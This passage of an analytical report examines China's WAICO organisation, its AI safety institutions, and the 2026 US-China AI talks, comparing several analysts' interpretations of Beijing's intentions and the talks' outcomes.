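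The agreement and Xi's offers strongly support his judgement on substance. The evidence on intent is more mixed. Any state may apply and the Western governments chose not to, which weakens the competitive account's claim that the absence of Western democracies "is the point". WAICO's function of aligning members' rules and standards is better evidence for that account. Basu had predicted in May that China would use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus and then coordinate positions at the UN, and this clause would let it do so. Engagement also depends on WAICO having work for others to engage with. Graylin suggested watching over the following 90 days for its first work programme and for any OECD member seeking observer status, but the foreign ministry's statement of 9 November mentioned neither.

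### What does Beijing want from it?

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers WAICO both a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a "pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning Chinese chips, cloud services and models. The agreement supports her second point, since a platform to match supply and demand among members would suit the country with the most to supply. Just before the conference, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and modify its trained parameters. It came close to the best American systems. Chatham House argues that China's bid to write the rules would make little progress without models like this.

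Profit alone would be an odd motive, however. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in CEIAS that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can download. China could gain influence over the systems other countries build on, but it may not be willing to give models away for that indefinitely. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models.

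Critics concerned with human rights think China wants to spread state control of information. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues that WAICO could help do this without replacing any existing body. By training officials and setting standards, it could make China's approach seem normal, and members could then promote that approach in more influential forums. Wang, writing four months before WAICO was founded, gives an example of how controls might spread with the technology. The China Media Project, a research group, examined a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

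That is evidence of an effect but only weak evidence of a purpose. Chinese law requires developers to build such controls into models for the home market, so they could reach Uganda without anyone in Beijing planning it. Sacks has argued that Chinese open models do not censor uniformly and that users can change the restrictions. According to Wang, some companies tried to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model and failed. Neither point settles what WAICO is for, and none of the functions in its agreement concerns political content. But the action plan, as Wang points out, does not mention access to information or freedom of expression either, and a government seeking international cover for censorship would find nothing in it to object to.

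Kristy Loke, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, argues that Washington's sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018, and later its chip controls, pushed China to make core technologies at home while keeping its links to innovators abroad. She sees Xi's speech in Shanghai as the culmination of that policy of openness. Her account explains why Beijing wants foreign partners and talks so much about barriers, but it explains less well why Beijing needed a new treaty organisation, because Chinese models were spreading widely without one.

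Triolo mentioned WAICO in only part of one sentence in the same Asia Society issue. He said that Xi had framed the conference around two themes, the need to keep AI safe and secure and the benefits of spreading AI, "including to the Global South" through the new organisation. Triolo was reporting how Xi presented WAICO, and he is closer to the development account than to the critics only in that he repeated it without objection. Unlike Graylin, he gave no verdict on intent, and he did not say whether he believed that account, whether WAICO competes with the UN or whether it is a sales channel. The rest of his contribution is about Chinese hardware and safety testing. His opposition to chip controls might incline him towards Loke's explanation, but he did not apply it to WAICO there.

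### The pressure to choose

The United States had also been gathering partners. It launched Pax Silica, a technology grouping, with six allies in December 2025, and by August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories. The AI Opportunity Statement, a separate text joined by 35 countries, dates from June. According to ChinaTechNews, the State Department then drafted a letter to warn those 35 governments against "duplicative initiatives" and to argue that a country that joins every group really belongs to none.

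The draft named neither China nor WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. It is evidence of what some American officials wanted, but no government is known to have changed course because of it. A State Department spokesperson was more direct, telling Semafor that China's offers begin with promises of partnership and "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure".

Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed Beijing's proposed institutions, but 28 of China's partners signed up in July. His expectation that developing countries would keep dealing with every side has proved more accurate. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet the head of the country's ICT commission told Semafor that "America leads the pack" in AI. He is developing a national system on which local start-ups can use either American or Chinese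 models. Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants that is trained on government data and runs on an IBM mainframe.

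## China's safety institutions and the talks with Washington, 2026

In earlier years Chinese leaders usually left safety to the end of their remarks on AI. Xi gave it prominence in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, calling for an early warning system and speaking of "loss of control" over AI. In his contribution to Graylin and colleagues, Triolo called the remarks "groundbreaking" and thought they showed that foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. One leading safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

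Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, agrees that the wording was new. Xi had raised loss of control in January at a Politburo session on future technologies, but she knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it to AI specifically. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. Arcesati is less sure that China's leaders are concerned about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power.

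Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, Triolo's former firm, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argues that Chinese leaders could treat dangerous models as a distant problem while their own companies lagged, but no longer can. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Such rules would be better evidence of a policy change than the speech.

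### A network instead of an institute

Triolo wrote that Beijing was building a network of laboratories, research institutes and standards bodies, with CnAISDA as one part of it. Foreign observers had asked for about two years where China's AI safety institute was, a question he now thought "may have been the wrong one all along." He compared the network to semiconductors and quantum technology, where the Chinese government also relies on overlapping institutions.

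In Triolo's account, the Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of the technical work. It trains its own large models, which he argues makes it a better evaluator. Besides questioning the finished model, testers may need saved versions from different stages of training and data on its internal activity, and they have to check whether its training data included the test answers. The laboratory's OpenCompass system runs hundreds of tests on open and proprietary models so researchers can compare successive generations. At the conference its director, Zhou Bowen, presented a single process for testing a model's abilities, its safety and its behaviour when it uses tools or acts as an agent.

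This assessment has some outside support. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that the laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's, and a competitor's agreement is stronger evidence than a conference presentation.

Triolo wrote that institutes in Beijing concentrate on which risks to test for and why. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance works on international evaluation standards. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the scientist Zeng Yi, studies catastrophic and existential risks, including those from highly autonomous systems.

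Triolo had reservations about the arrangement. The Shanghai laboratory develops models, receives government support, has commercial interests and might have to judge its competitors. He found little public evidence that it could demand access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions. He wrote that China still had to combine these institutions into a trusted, independent evaluator. The old question of where to find China's safety institute therefore had some merit, because it was also about who could inspect a dangerous model before its public release, and a network of researchers without that power does not resolve it.

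### What officials and laboratories mean by safety

Alvin Wang Graylin attended the same conference and gave a less encouraging account. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Officials paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse. Commercial laboratories treated safety as compliance with government rules and gave little priority to loss of control over AI. Several developers argued that American chip restrictions made AI less safe because a company short of computing power would cut corners on testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, though the argument is plausible.

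Graylin and Triolo were mostly describing different people. Triolo drew largely on institutions that specialise in safety, while Graylin drew largely on commercial developers and people close to the regulators. But Graylin also noted that loss of control was gaining attention in some safety institutions, and the two accounts overlap on the Shanghai laboratory, which builds models and studies their dangers.

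Triolo and Graylin still differ over the Chinese government's views. Triolo thought the official meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen beyond public safety and social stability, while Graylin thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with Chinese officials. Graylin recommended starting with the risk that criminals and terrorists might use AI for cyberattacks or weapons. His contacts may have been describing habits that had not had time to change since Xi's speech a few days earlier.

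Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment gives some support to both. He writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the Cyberspace Administration already makes developers register their models and test them before release. For most of the past five years it has mainly looked for politically unwelcome content, as Graylin's contacts said, but over roughly the last two years it has turned to other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. In 2025 two of its subordinate bodies published a framework that covers loss of human control, and officials are now using it to plan technical standards.

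Some laboratory leaders, including Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, have also begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, according to an article from Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS. Such remarks do not show how much staff time or computing power a company gives to safety, so they do little to weaken Graylin's finding.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had already identified the underlying weakness as an "expertise-authority gap": the people who know how to test advanced models lack the power to act on the results, and the officials with that power lack the expertise. In China, the Shanghai laboratory has the expertise and the Cyberspace Administration has the power. The paper has no byline, but it matches one that Triolo said he had written with Graylin.

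They found the same gap in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI safety institute, has more experience testing models than any other part of the government, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. An executive order in June set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, but developers don't have to submit their systems.

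### Washington and Beijing first

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The month before, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could find previously unknown flaws in software, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to stop such models from reaching groups outside government control. Chinese officials confirmed the talks, but Triolo and Graylin noted that Washington had issued no matching statement.

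In *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, an interview with Grace Shao for AI Proem recorded shortly before the Shanghai conference, Triolo said the United States and China should first reach a minimal agreement on controls for the most advanced models. He would start with them because, by his rough estimate, 90 per cent of the important activity takes place in those two countries. A neutral international body could follow, perhaps comparable to the one that oversees nuclear technology, but he thought it was still far off.

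The Chinese government gives the UN the central role, and some Chinese scholars would object to Triolo's view that the US and China should go first. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports exchanges with Washington on testing and incidents but says global governance must not become a closed club of technological powers. Triolo's estimate is a good reason to start with the two countries that build the models, but not to limit governance to them. Singer, who also wants them to go first, points out that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to reach every country.

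Triolo also told Shao that he disliked the idea of an AI race, in which the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other. He expected AI's abilities to grow gradually and doubted that models would soon design decisive weapons. But fear of losing the race could do damage immediately. The United States might ban Chinese open models and China might stop releasing them, while distrust kept the two governments from cooperating against criminals and terrorists.

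He did say that AI systems were starting to improve parts of the technology around them without human help. If that process accelerates, a lead of a few months could matter more than his account of gradual progress suggests. His point about criminals and terrorists holds either way, because the winner would still have to worry about them.

Triolo also doubted that a pause would work. He thought nobody would agree to one, and that if they did, they would have no good way to decide when to restart. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since given some reason to think that developers might hold back. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, he told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. But Triolo's objection still applies to two rival governments, which, unlike a company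 slowing down on its own terms, would need a way to check each other and a rule for restarting.

Triolo described the coming talks as a "last chance" to bring advanced AI under some control, and the next couple of months as critical. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which he and Graylin expected the process to take at least one to two years. They thought it might produce exchanges between testing bodies, political oversight and a few narrow measures against cyber and biological misuse. They expected it to address loss of control only in the most optimistic case. The two views are consistent if he meant that the governments urgently had to begin. If he meant "last chance" literally, he gave little evidence for such a deadline beyond the speed of the technology.

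Triolo and Graylin wanted the talks to include the American testing centre and the Energy Department, which has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. They said they would watch for Zeng Yi on the Chinese side as a sign of Beijing's approach, and they hoped the talks would push China to give real powers to a few of CnAISDA's members. Sheehan would have the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, lead the Chinese delegation, and the Cyberspace Administration discuss mandatory testing, because it already runs the tests. His choice is more realistic for talks meant to change Chinese rules, though he says the Cyberspace Administration has little experience of discussing those rules with foreign officials.

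### Geneva and the price of an agreement

American and Chinese officials had tried AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel on security and AI risks.

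Triolo and Graylin disagree with Singer about the Americans. They wrote that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council had staffed the channel, and that neither side had involved institutions with both technical skill and authority over advanced models. Sheehan's list of the delegations also complicates Singer's account of the Chinese. A foreign ministry department led for Beijing, but the Cyberspace Administration and the science and industry ministries also took part, though they may not have sent technical experts.

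In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a result Concordia AI credits to the Geneva meeting. The affirmation was a declaration of principle, and the channel did not continue under the next US administration.

Singer concludes from Geneva that Washington should again reject "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. He wants narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. He does not spell out his objection to the trade, but his description of testing as immature and largely unstandardised in both countries supports a strong one. The United States could not take back chips it had delivered, and it would have no reliable way to check whether China had kept its promises.

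In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view, that Washington should consider such a trade. Triolo makes a more limited argument there. Replying to an Anthropic policy memo, he wrote that a strategy of "sharper competitive denial" would make technical safety talks harder. Graylin comes closer to a bargain by proposing to take a few less sensitive Chinese companies off American restriction lists as a conditional trial. This is a safer concession than chips because Washington could put a company back on a list.

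Triolo suggested that the talks could set up a "crisis management mechanism", with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) replied that this was too ambitious for governments that trust each other so little. They preferred regular exchanges in which experts share testing methods and neither country makes its own precautions depend on the other's. They would keep chip controls and China's policy on open models off the agenda. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, supports crisis channels but opposes any binding commitment.

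A method exchange would be easier to start and might build the expertise that both governments lack, but it would do little in an emergency. If an AI system attacked a power grid, officials would need to know whom to call and how to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Graylin suggested as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow concluded while they expected to remain adversaries. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, drew on the later US-China talks about military encounters at sea and recommended regular, narrowly scoped meetings.

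### From Washington to Shenzhen

In July, Triolo told Quartz (2026) that he expected the first meeting to settle only "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model". Quartz also reported that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks, though after Geneva it had a reputation for preferring the opposite.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, the two men Triolo had expected to lead the talks, met in New York in the week of 21 September. Both are economic officials, and Roytburg mentions no testing body on either side. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. On 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human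 control.

By 26 September both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The channel went further than the exchange of methods that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted. It resembled part of Triolo's crisis mechanism but lacked the red lines. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

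The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions a frontier model. The difference in names may be harmless, but officials on an emergency line will need to agree on what they are reporting.

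Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Washington had tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting. If so, China was again willing to talk despite the chip controls, which counts somewhat against Triolo's warning about competitive denial. But he was writing about technical cooperation, and a promise between leaders is much easier to give than access to a laboratory's test results.

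Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 declaration well beyond nuclear weapons. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

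The September statements had promised another round of the dialogue by November, and it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation replaced it. The minimal agreement on advanced models that Triolo proposed had at least become a subject of negotiation, but his proposed neutral international body had not. Trump's rejection of global rules makes such a body unlikely while he is president.
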